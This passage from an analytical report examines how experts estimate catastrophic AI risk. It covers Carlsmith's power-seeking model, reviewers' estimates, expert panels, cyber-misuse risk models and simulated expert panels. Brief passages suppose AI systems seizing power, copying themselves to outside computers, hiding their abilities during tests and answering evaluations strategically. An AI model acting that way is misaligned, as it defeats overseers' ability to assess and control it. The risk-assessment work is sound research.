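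Small changes in opinion change the result a lot. If we change only steps 3 and 5, using answers that readers of the report gave, the product rises to 19% (with 75% for step 3 and 80% for step 5) or falls to 1% (with 15% and 20%). When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, his results ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The estimates of the twelve experts in EPA's fine-particle study varied about as much as Carlsmith's own.

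He acknowledges that the numbers are unstable and that his wording isn't precise enough for a prediction market. He hopes mainly to make disagreement more productive. A clairvoyant would have trouble judging "strong incentives" and "much harder", but much less trouble judging $1 trillion of damage.

Step 6 has a different problem, because it depends on values. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. One reader of the report gave this step only 50%, partly because the AI systems' values might turn out better than ours. EPA's task force would leave such a question to officials. A regulator could stop at step 5, where the product of Carlsmith's probabilities is 5.4%.

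### What other people put into the same model

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects twelve of the reviews, along with some of his replies. An economist who works on AI also wrote one but declined to make it public.

The totals run from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to over 77%. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest. Half of the twelve are at 2% or below, and the other half are at 3.5% or above. These are the step-by-step answers of six reviewers, with Carlsmith's for comparison:

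| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous AI engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
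| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, but thought that if dangerous ones were built, they would very probably do enormous damage. The engineer thought the systems were almost certainly coming and expected people to learn from early accidents in time. If strategic systems arrived next year, Wallace's answers would imply a risk of about 17%, while the engineer's would still imply about 2.5%. A regulator who had seen only the totals could not have predicted this difference.

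In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put nearly the same questions to a group of superforecasters, again with funding from Open Philanthropy. Their combined estimate of the overall probability was 1%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower ones to the last three, with only 5% for step 5. Carlsmith read their arguments and changed his estimate only a little. He said that few of the arguments persuaded him and that he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions.

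Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, entered his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had set step 4 too low and 4% was more accurate. Entering his numbers first was a sensible way to avoid being influenced by Carlsmith's, but Shah had commented on an earlier stage of the project, so their views weren't independent.

Besides Shah, Carlsmith thanks Hubinger, Christiano, Katja Grace, Garfinkel and Nate Soares in his acknowledgements. Garfinkel and Soares later wrote two of the twelve reviews. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI are "*heavily* selected" for being worried about it, and that he is too.

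Carlsmith's report still does better on peer review than most published estimates. Readers can see what the critics objected to and how Carlsmith answered some of them, which few journals allow. But his employer chose the reviewers, and they second-guessed the judgments, which EPA's task force says reviewers shouldn't do. They acted more like a loosely organised panel than like referees checking a method. The report may have had a more conventional review later, when Carlsmith cut it to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume. One of the volume's editors was Thorstad, the reviewer with the lowest total.

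### Does splitting the question lower the answer?

Some critics think the total is low because the estimate was split into six steps, a problem they call the multiple-stage fallacy. A cautious person who never goes above 80% on any step would get a total of at most about 51% with three steps and 26% with six, even if the facts about AI were the same.

Carlsmith tried to test this by rewriting the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also reworded the steps so that each described things going well, and got the same result. This is weak evidence, as he says, because he was used to thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

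Soares, who later co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave his three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His total is high mainly because he was pessimistic at every step. Having fewer steps than Carlsmith explains little of the gap between them, since someone who gave 85% to Carlsmith's first step and 95% to each of the other five would still reach 66%.

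In a small survey reported in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates asked 42 readers of AI risk forums to estimate the probability of each of six similar steps, and also the overall risk. The average answers to the steps multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Splitting the question may therefore lower the result somewhat, though by far less than people's estimates differ. A better test would randomly assign experts to the six-step or three-step version, much as Grace and colleagues did with the wordings in their survey.

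Carlsmith's main reply is that a single guess has its own bias. Someone who is asked how likely a parcel is to arrive by Friday may say 90% without thinking about the customs check, the strike at the depot and the missing flat number. Asking about each obstacle separately lowers the estimate, and should, because the obstacles are real. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, a forecaster who never lists them may well guess too high.

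### Steps that depend on one another

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones occur, so multiplying his numbers is correct however closely the steps are connected. This answers another objection, that the steps aren't independent. The objection would hold if he had estimated each step separately and then multiplied, which is the mistake EPA's task force warns about.

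It is hard to imagine the earlier steps properly. To answer step 5, Carlsmith has to picture a world in which AI systems have already seized enough power to do $1 trillion of damage. In that world, people ignored or mishandled the earlier warnings, so they may well mishandle the next one. Someone who pictures today's world instead will give too low a number. Carlsmith raised his estimate for step 4 because of what the earlier steps would imply, but nobody can tell whether he raised it enough. An interviewer could help by asking the expert to describe that world in detail before asking for the probability.

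Connected answers also make a group's estimates harder to summarise. The superforecasters' combined answers to the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their combined total was 1%. Such a gap can arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose one person gives two steps 90% each, for a total of 81%, and another gives them 10% each, for a total of 1%. Their totals average 41%, but averaging their answers to each step first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to only 25%. People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the next, and averaging the steps first hides that. A regulator should therefore ask for each person's total as well as their steps.

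### Routes that the model leaves out

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems could take over without all six steps happening. A company might build a strategic system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or release one by accident. Systems without all three properties might seek power too. For this reason he describes estimates based on his steps as lower bounds, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. (The 5% is a lower bound only if his six inputs are right. If they're too high, the true risk could be smaller.)

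His one or two extra percentage points for such cases are small compared with some reviewers' adjustments. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He may see a lot of danger outside the six steps, or he may distrust the multiplication, a concern he also raised.

Carlsmith's model also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm, such as engineered plagues and AI-backed dictatorships, so his 5% is not an estimate of the total risk from AI. Lifland put the risk from power-seeking AI at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

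Soares and Lifland object more fundamentally that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he should have listed what must go right to avoid one. Each added condition lowers the chance that all of them are met, so the estimate depends on whether the list contains conditions for catastrophe or for survival. If humanity's survival depends on four independent things, each with an 80% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is only 41%.

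The right comparison for AI depends on whether one successful safeguard is enough. For some of Carlsmith's steps it is, since the other steps don't matter if nobody can build the systems. For step 5 the house seems a better comparison, because many companies and governments might each have to keep their own systems under control for decades. Carlsmith covers all of that with a single estimate of 40%.

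### Why one simulation gave 1.6%

Bates used his survey to argue that the risk is probably much lower than most people in these debates believe. Unlike Carlsmith's, his question had no deadline and assumed that someone invents human-level AI, so his results aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

For each step, Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied these answers together, rather than multiplying the average answers. He repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and roughly one in twenty was 50% or more. He summarised them all as 1.6%.

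Most of the results are small because most combinations of six answers include at least one fairly low answer, and one is enough to make the whole product small. If one respondent gives a step 1%, the product can't exceed 1%, even if every other step gets 100%.

The average result is much higher. The computer drew each step separately, so the average must be close to the product of the average answers, 18.7%. The 1.6% is instead the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.

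A regulator should use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities rather than the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose half the unlabelled tins in a cupboard carry a 0.1% chance of food poisoning and the other half carry a 20% chance. Someone who eats from one at random has about a 10% chance of falling ill, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 1.6%, the same as Bates's figure. Hospital planners shouldn't use that figure, because they would have too few beds for most of the patients.

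An official who wants to know the expected harm likewise needs the average, which in Bates's data is almost twelve times 1.6%. Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean for combining different people's opinions, but handling one's own uncertainty is a separate question.

Bates is more careful than readers might assume from his headline figure. He stresses that the spread matters more than any single number, and that if we don't live in a low-risk world, the danger is probably much greater than people think. He also checked that the simulation doesn't lower the risk estimate by itself. When he ran it with inputs that varied only slightly around Carlsmith's, it gave almost exactly Carlsmith's result.

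The simulation still has two weaknesses. First, it draws each step from a different person, so it mixes pessimists' answers to some steps with optimists' answers to others. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the rest, this lowers the average for the same reason as in the example of the two people. Bates concedes that the method fails when the steps are connected. Second, the simulation treats the differing answers of 42 forum readers as if they described different possible worlds. When half of the combinations give a low probability, we learn something about what those readers think, but very little about whether our world is safe.

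Disagreement over one step, whether an AI system that had gained some power could go on to disempower humanity, contributed most to the gap between the low and high totals. The respondents as a whole gave this step a probability of 57%, and the 14 who called themselves experts gave it 76%. A regulator with a limited budget for elicitation might start with that step.

### What showing the steps adds

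Critics can dispute a particular step of Carlsmith's model, but they can do little with a bare number except state another one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for step 3 and later steps needs a strong version of instrumental convergence (the idea that power helps with almost any goal). He concludes that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version.

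Replacing Carlsmith's estimate for step 3 with Thorstad's 0.1%, and changing nothing else, lowers the total from 5% to about one in 8,000. But showing that a claim is unproven doesn't show that it's false, so someone whom Thorstad convinced might reasonably lower step 3 only to 20%, which would make the total about 2.6%.

Evidence can also be applied to individual steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so a reader can see which part of the argument a given finding supports. If researchers show that systems trained to behave well still do so in new situations, the probability for step 3 should fall. If a company catches its own system copying itself to outside computers, the probability for step 3 or step 4 should rise. Hubinger's 10% might change too, but nobody else could say by how much.

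Carlsmith's inputs are still one man's judgments. No interviewer questioned him about them, and nobody has tested his calibration. As EFSA would require, he warned readers several times not to rely on the result, but people who quote his 5% usually leave the warning out. A regulator could keep his steps, make the wording more precise and get the numbers from a properly chosen panel.

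## Do structured panels and the risk models built on them come closer?

A group led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to split risks into steps and also use a panel. Carlsmith worked out his steps without a panel, and Saeri and colleagues had a large panel but didn't split their risks into steps.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Of these, 214 (79%) completed every round, whereas the 2022 tournament lost about half of its experts.

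The experts first said which of the 24 risks they knew about, then judged the severity of only those. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm. One anonymous expert, judging unfair discrimination, put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe", reasoning that companies are rapidly bringing biased systems into hiring, credit and healthcare. The spread of points shows how unsure the expert is, which a single number would not.

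The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm. Two of them are shown here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

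The average number of points on the bottom level is the panel's probability of catastrophe by late 2030. These are five of the 18 risks that reached at least 10% with business as usual:

| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
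| AI misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Each row comes from a different, overlapping group of people, so small gaps between rows mean little.

### What the threshold includes

The panel's scale lists a million deaths as a catastrophe, which is a clear threshold, but it also lists a "global loss of privacy", and a clairvoyant would have to ask how much privacy people must lose. On average, the experts gave a 12.8% chance that AI systems would cause a catastrophe by inadvertently spreading false information. Some may have pictured a million deaths from bad medical advice, and others the "global breakdown of truth and trust" that the scale also lists, in which case the average combines estimates of different events.

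Saeri and colleagues concede that the experts may have pictured different kinds of harm, and that the levels may not match across columns. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Equating the loss of democracy with a number of deaths is a value judgment, which EPA's task force would leave to officials.

The organisers tested the scale in advance by having six experts complete a pilot version while thinking aloud. The experts objected that the original financial threshold of $10 billion was too low, since some of the risks already cause that much damage every year, and the organisers raised it to $100 billion. A pilot should catch this kind of problem, but the correction left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now fits none of the levels.

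### Why nobody should add up the 24 figures

Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance each would add up to at least 180%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. The total is too high because it counts the same disaster several times. For example, a terrorist attack with a biological weapon made using AI would plausibly belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they overlapped completely, it could be as low as the highest figure for any single risk, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for an overall probability, which would have been useful here, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

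The tournament's medians for 2030 are much lower than these figures, at 0.01% for superforecasters and 0.35% for AI experts, but the tournament asked only about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. The panel would count a disaster that killed two million people as a catastrophe. The tournament wouldn't, and it also excluded financial losses of any size. The panel's figures are also means, while the tournament's are medians, which are usually lower on such questions.

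Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is a much lower threshold for deaths than the panel's and a higher one for money. Agreement to within an order of magnitude is also a loose standard, since a forecast of about 2% would still agree with the panel's 21.5%.

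### How the panel does on the four conditions

The study does well on transparency. Saeri and colleagues put their data online and discuss the study's limitations at length. They list many of the panellists as co-authors but keep individual answers anonymous, much as EPA's task force recommends. They also name their sponsor, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but had no influence on the analysis. (Two of the bank's employees are among the co-authors.)

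They also published three to five of the experts' comments on each risk, chosen partly for reflecting a pattern across several experts. That criterion tends to exclude the reasons behind unusual answers, which EPA's task force especially wants.

The elicitation was more careful than in Grace's survey, but it still had gaps. The experts all read the same definitions, saw charts of the group's answers, and could read one another's comments along with an AI-written summary. Saeri and colleagues don't mention a briefing book, and they asked no seed questions. They acknowledge that their experts have no track record as forecasters and may be less well calibrated than people who do. In later rounds the survey filled in each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave a number unchanged without reconsidering it.

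Of the conditions they tried to meet, the organisers did least well on representativeness. They invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of these (20%) took part. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form or other outreach, for which nobody can calculate a response rate.

To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated is unlikely to have spent two years working on them. Saeri and colleagues accept that self-nominated experts may be unusually worried, and that people may be most worried about the risks they specialise in. The panel also included only nine people from the companies that build the most advanced AI and only twelve from government.

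The two policy scenarios are the most useful part for an official, but the second is only one sentence long. Experts had to imagine that organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". One expert may have pictured voluntary safety tests and another a licensing law. The organisers kept the description short because they reasonably feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. But an official who reads that mitigations cut the risk from 21.5% to 12% still can't tell which mitigations to adopt.

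Saeri and colleagues do not describe any independent peer review of their method. Reviewers may be hard to find because so many specialists are co-authors.

### Is a 10% chance "intolerable"?

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would classify a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable" and would probably require someone to reduce it. In their conclusion, they change "many" to "most". They cite two sources for the claim, both about dam safety in the United States.

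The authors say in a footnote that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They call 10% a reference level for comparing the risks, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. The argument would be easy to accept if the 10% were an established frequency, because it works out at about 2% a year, and it's hard to imagine any authority tolerating a dam with a 2% chance each year of killing a million people.

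Even if the experts overestimated the risk tenfold, a 1% chance in five years would still be far too high for an event that kills a million people. But the panel's catastrophe might instead be a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies, and rules written to protect people who live below a dam are little help in deciding how often a country can tolerate that. Because the experts gave one probability for all ten kinds of harm, nobody can work out how much of the 10% concerns deaths.

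Saeri and colleagues can therefore claim only that the risk is intolerable by the standards of dam safety if the experts are roughly right and enough of the catastrophes they imagined were deadly. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest a better order. Regulators would first set the level of risk society will tolerate, AI developers would then estimate their systems' risks, and independent experts would audit the estimates before regulators compared them with that level. They leave the choice of level to policymakers.

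### From a panel to a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with a much more specific harm. They choose a type of attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that uses ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small companies. They then estimate the yearly damage from four quantities:

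expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The team further splits the probability of success into steps, such as getting into the network and collecting confidential files. It first estimates every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on past incidents where it can. Then it asks how much AI would change each one.

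To answer that, the team needs to link an AI system's test results to what criminals could do with it. AI companies already publish many such results, but Touzet and colleagues point out that these are inputs to a risk estimate and don't measure risk. Knowing that an AI system can solve a hard hacking puzzle, for example, isn't enough to estimate how much criminals could steal with it.

Murray and colleagues link test results to probabilities by asking experts about an imaginary language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The experts are told the hardest puzzle the model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and they estimate how likely the gang is to succeed at a given step with the model's help. They do this for about five puzzles of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve. When a company releases a new system, analysts can test it and read the probability off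 the curve.

The experts answer under the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method named after its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

### One parameter worked through

One step in such an attack is writing the malicious software. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same team, estimated how likely attackers are to succeed at this step. It used puzzles from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking challenges, and its experts started from a 25% chance of success for attackers without a language model.

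In the first stage, an expert working alone studies a puzzle and the background material, then writes down the lowest and highest plausible probabilities, her best guess, and how confident she is that the truth lies in her range. She might write 30%, 60%, 45% and "80% confident". Thinking about both extremes before the best guess should make her less overconfident.

In the second stage, the organisers bring the experts together to discuss their answers, especially where they disagree. In the full method, superforecasters also question the experts' reasons. Each expert then makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first and doesn't have to agree with the group.

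Finally, to combine the answers, the organisers turn each expert's range into a probability curve. A computer draws values from these curves thousands of times and calculates the damage each time. In each run, it takes all its values from one expert, which avoids the mixing of pessimists and optimists that weakened Bates's simulation.

Some invented numbers show how much one parameter can matter. Suppose 100 gangs make 10 attempts each per year, the other steps together succeed 20% of the time, and each successful attack costs $1 million. If the gangs manage to write the software 25% of the time, and then 50% of the time with AI, the expected damage doubles:

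100 × 10 × (0.25 × 0.20) × $1 million = $50 million

100 × 10 × (0.50 × 0.20) × $1 million = $100 million

The real study put this question to two panels of human experts, which provides a rare direct check on whether a second panel would agree with the first. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the second panel's answers were consistently lower, by an average of 16.6 percentage points. If the first panel said 50% and the second said 33%, the expected damage in the example would fall from $100 million to $66 million.

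That difference is large for an insurer but small for this field, where informed people can differ 250-fold on the probability of an existential catastrophe. Asking about one step, with a stated baseline and a concrete puzzle, seems to keep the answers much closer together.

### What the risk models leave out

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and colleagues believe it would also work for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only for cybercrime. They don't claim that it works for gradual harms such as lost jobs.

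Even for cybercrime, the team estimates damage in dollars over about the next 12 months, not the probability of an AI catastrophe. It chooses its scenarios partly because similar attacks have happened before, and it gives no total across them. An AI catastrophe would be a rare, highly damaging event. The team says that its method probably underestimates risk when a few such events cause most of the damage, and that they need separate models.

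Two other simplifications tend to make the estimate too low. The calculation leaves out routes that the team hasn't thought of. It also doesn't link the experts' estimate of how many more criminals AI would attract to the probability of success, although more criminals would probably try when attacks are more likely to work.

These problems came up at a workshop where 22 experts discussed the state of the field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports from the workshop that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk. A government can use a lower bound to decide which defence to pay for first, but not to conclude that an AI system is safe enough to release, because the risk these methods leave out could be large.

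Workshop participants also questioned the habit of treating a model's parameters as independent. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the probabilities of both steps should rise together. A ten-parameter model has 45 pairs of parameters, and nobody has the data to estimate how every pair is related. Without that data, extra detail can make a guess look more accurate than it is, so some participants preferred simpler models.

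The test results also have weaknesses. Once AI systems solve every puzzle in a collection, the curve gives no information about stronger systems. A system might also hide its abilities during testing. Murray and colleagues expect that if the model realistically allowed for abilities the tests miss, this would be its largest source of uncertainty.

### Checking the estimates before anything happens

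Researchers can check a flood model against a century of floods, but Jackson and colleagues explain that a model of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, and that waiting for the catastrophes would defeat its purpose. They suggest testing parts of the model instead. For example, researchers could measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI system than without it, and compare the result with the panel's estimate for that part of the model. Such a test could show publicly that the experts' estimate was wrong, which makes it a much better check on them than a question about 2100.

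Murray and colleagues also tested their own review process. They altered three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert with a warning that it might contain false values. The results for the three were mixed:

| Step | Team's figure | False figure | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
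| Gaining administrator powers | 70% | 90% | "A little high, too" |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Didn't expect this step to be a significant obstacle |

The team concludes that the process works as planned. The expert leaned towards the original figure every time, but he was only one person, he was looking for errors, and he called a false 90% just "a little high". In its notes on all three steps, the team warns that the source material is weak.

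Independent reviewers may be hard to find here too. Malcolm Murray led the work on the method, co-wrote the workshop paper and is listed as a co-author of the Delphi study. Mario Fritz, who tested AI systems as panellists, is also an author of the cyberattack paper that used them. The same people currently produce the methods and much of the commentary on them. This is not improper in a new field, but EPA's task force wants reviewers who had no part in the work.

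Transparency is also harder for a model of attacks than for a survey, because a detailed account of which steps stop criminals, and which AI abilities would help them, could be useful to criminals. Workshop participants favoured publishing the general findings and reserving the details for trusted technical bodies. That seems sensible, but most outsiders could not then rerun the calculation.

### Language models as panellists

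Murray and colleagues say that the IDEA protocol can take up to a month of part-time effort per risk model from people who understand both AI and cybercrime, and few people do. They have therefore experimented with simulated experts. They ask a language model to answer as five different specialists, such as someone hired to break into companies' systems to test them, and average the answers.

Lorenz and Fritz tested this idea more thoroughly. They gave simulated panels the scores of various AI systems on three sets of hacking tasks, hid one score and asked the panel to estimate it. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Averaging the other scores would have been wrong by 12 to 20 points. The panels' accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and the tasks, so it depended on knowing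 what they were judging.

But the panellists were overconfident, as human experts usually are. The true score fell inside their stated ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the tasks.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. On the question about malicious software, GPT-5.1's answers differed from the first human panel's by 5 points on average, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. Claude's differed by 12.8 points. In a ransomware study, the simulated panels were close to the humans on probabilities but less so on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers. On one question about melting ice sheets, the human median for sea-level rise for 2050 with strong warming was 120 millimetres, while the simulated panels' medians were about 65.

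Agreement with people is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either group is right, because nobody knows the true probability that a gang with a chatbot can write working ransomware. Estimates of the hidden scores could be checked against the real ones, but estimating one AI system's test score from other systems' results is a different skill from estimating what criminals will do.

A simulated panel is also less varied than it looks. In the ransomware study, answers from different invented specialists on the same language model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, and by only 0.5 after the specialists were given a summary of one another's views. Answers from the same specialist on different language models still differed by 4.4 points. Five specialists on one model are therefore rather like one person answering five times, and the narrow spread of their answers makes the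 estimate look more certain than it is.

### Would existing rules accept them as experts?

EPA's task force and EFSA wrote their guidance with human experts in mind. A language model has no career or professional references for EFSA to check, and it can't publicly stand behind its judgment, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks its experts to do. Conflicts of interest are a more serious obstacle. OpenAI makes GPT-5.1 and Anthropic makes Claude, and a finding that language models are dangerous would affect both companies. Jackson and colleagues add that the estimates come from the kind of system being assessed, and that more capable systems may recognise an evaluation and answer strategically. They also expect policymakers to trust human experts more, even where the models forecast as well or better.

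An agency would do better to treat the simulated experts' answers as the output of a computer model, for which people remain responsible. It could then publish the exact instructions, let others rerun them and have human experts review the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* warns against using its figures directly for decisions without further validation, because simulated experts are still experimental.

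EFSA's rules let staff roughly estimate the less influential parameters themselves. Language models could play a smaller role by helping with those estimates and with finding out which parameters are important.

They could also test questions before human experts see them. According to the background sheet in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. Most of the simulated panellists multiplied the two figures, although the question was only about victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the panellists' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. With a human panel, the organisers might have had to call everyone back.

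## Can anyone be shown to judge unprecedented events well?

The medians and averages from the surveys and panels gave every participant's answer equal weight. A regulator would rather give more weight to people who judge such questions well, if anyone could identify them.

A method of identifying good judges already exists for ordinary technical questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed it in the 1980s, and it is one of the three procedures in EFSA's guidance. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method for combining experts' answers based on their measured performance, but add that it is fairly demanding.

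### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In Cooke's method, the "classical model", experts answer the questions the regulator cares about and a set of seed questions from the same field. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second, and a 95% chance of lying below the third. Her numbers split the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

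The organisers then count how many of the true answers to the seed questions fell into each interval. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see roughly 1, 9, 9 and 1. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* measures the mismatch like this:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into interval i, and pᵢ is the share the expert predicted. D is zero if the shares match perfectly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, get a D at least this large. (It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

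An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones:

information score = average over the questions of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of a background range that interval i takes up. The background range covers every expert's numbers and the true answer, plus a margin at each end. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off.

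Suppose three experts, Ruth, Lena and Omar, each answer 20 seed questions, and the background range is always 0 to 100. Ruth's three numbers are always 30, 50 and 70. Lena and Omar are more confident and always give 40, 50 and 60. The cut-off is 0.01.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 82% |
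| Lena | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Omar | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 1.15 | 0.00016 | 0% |

Lena's calibration score comes from

D = 2 × 20 × [0.15 ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.45) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.45) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.05)] ≈ 6.1

A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as Lena about one time in ten, so she may just have been unlucky. Bad luck almost certainly doesn't explain Omar's result, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges he was 90% sure of.

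Calibration matters much more than information in this method. An expert who halves the width of her ranges roughly doubles her information score, but a few extra misses can divide her calibration score by a thousand. Because of the cut-off, experts get the most weight in the long run by stating what they believe.

Most experts do badly on this test. Across 49 studies from 2006 to 2019, 140 of 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, although most studies had one or two experts who scored above that. The subjects included volcanoes, airport safety, terrorism and political violence, so organisers have found usable seed questions even where the answers depend on people's decisions.

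Weighting experts by performance seems to help. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies. But the combined answers were scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting. Researchers can partly correct for this by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the others. They can rarely test the weights on the questions the regulator asked, because the answers usually aren't known.

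### Twenty-two experts on melting ice

The classical model has also produced estimates for the distant future. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used it to estimate how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will raise the sea by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Results from computer models of the ice varied too much to settle the question, and satellite records of the ice sheets covered only about 25 years.

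The team chose scientists who had recently published on ice sheets, aiming for a balance of age, gender and speciality. Thirteen met in Washington and nine near London, each group for two days. They discussed the questions together and then answered alone, which took about six to eight hours. For each ice sheet, they estimated snowfall, surface melting and ice flow into the sea under two fixed paths of global warming, so they did not have to guess what governments would do about emissions.

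Each expert also answered 16 seed questions. In its earlier study, run in 2012, the team had asked how much ice Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps gained or lost in 2009–2010. A specialist wouldn't know such a figure by heart but should be able to give a sensible range.

The calibration scores varied by seven orders of magnitude, and only eight of the 22 experts passed the cut-off of 0.01. These are their weighted estimates of the rise from melting ice:

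| Warming | Year | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 °C | 2100 | 26 cm | 3–81 cm |
| +5 °C | 2100 | 51 cm | 7–178 cm |
| +5 °C | 2200 | 130 cm | 5–750 cm |

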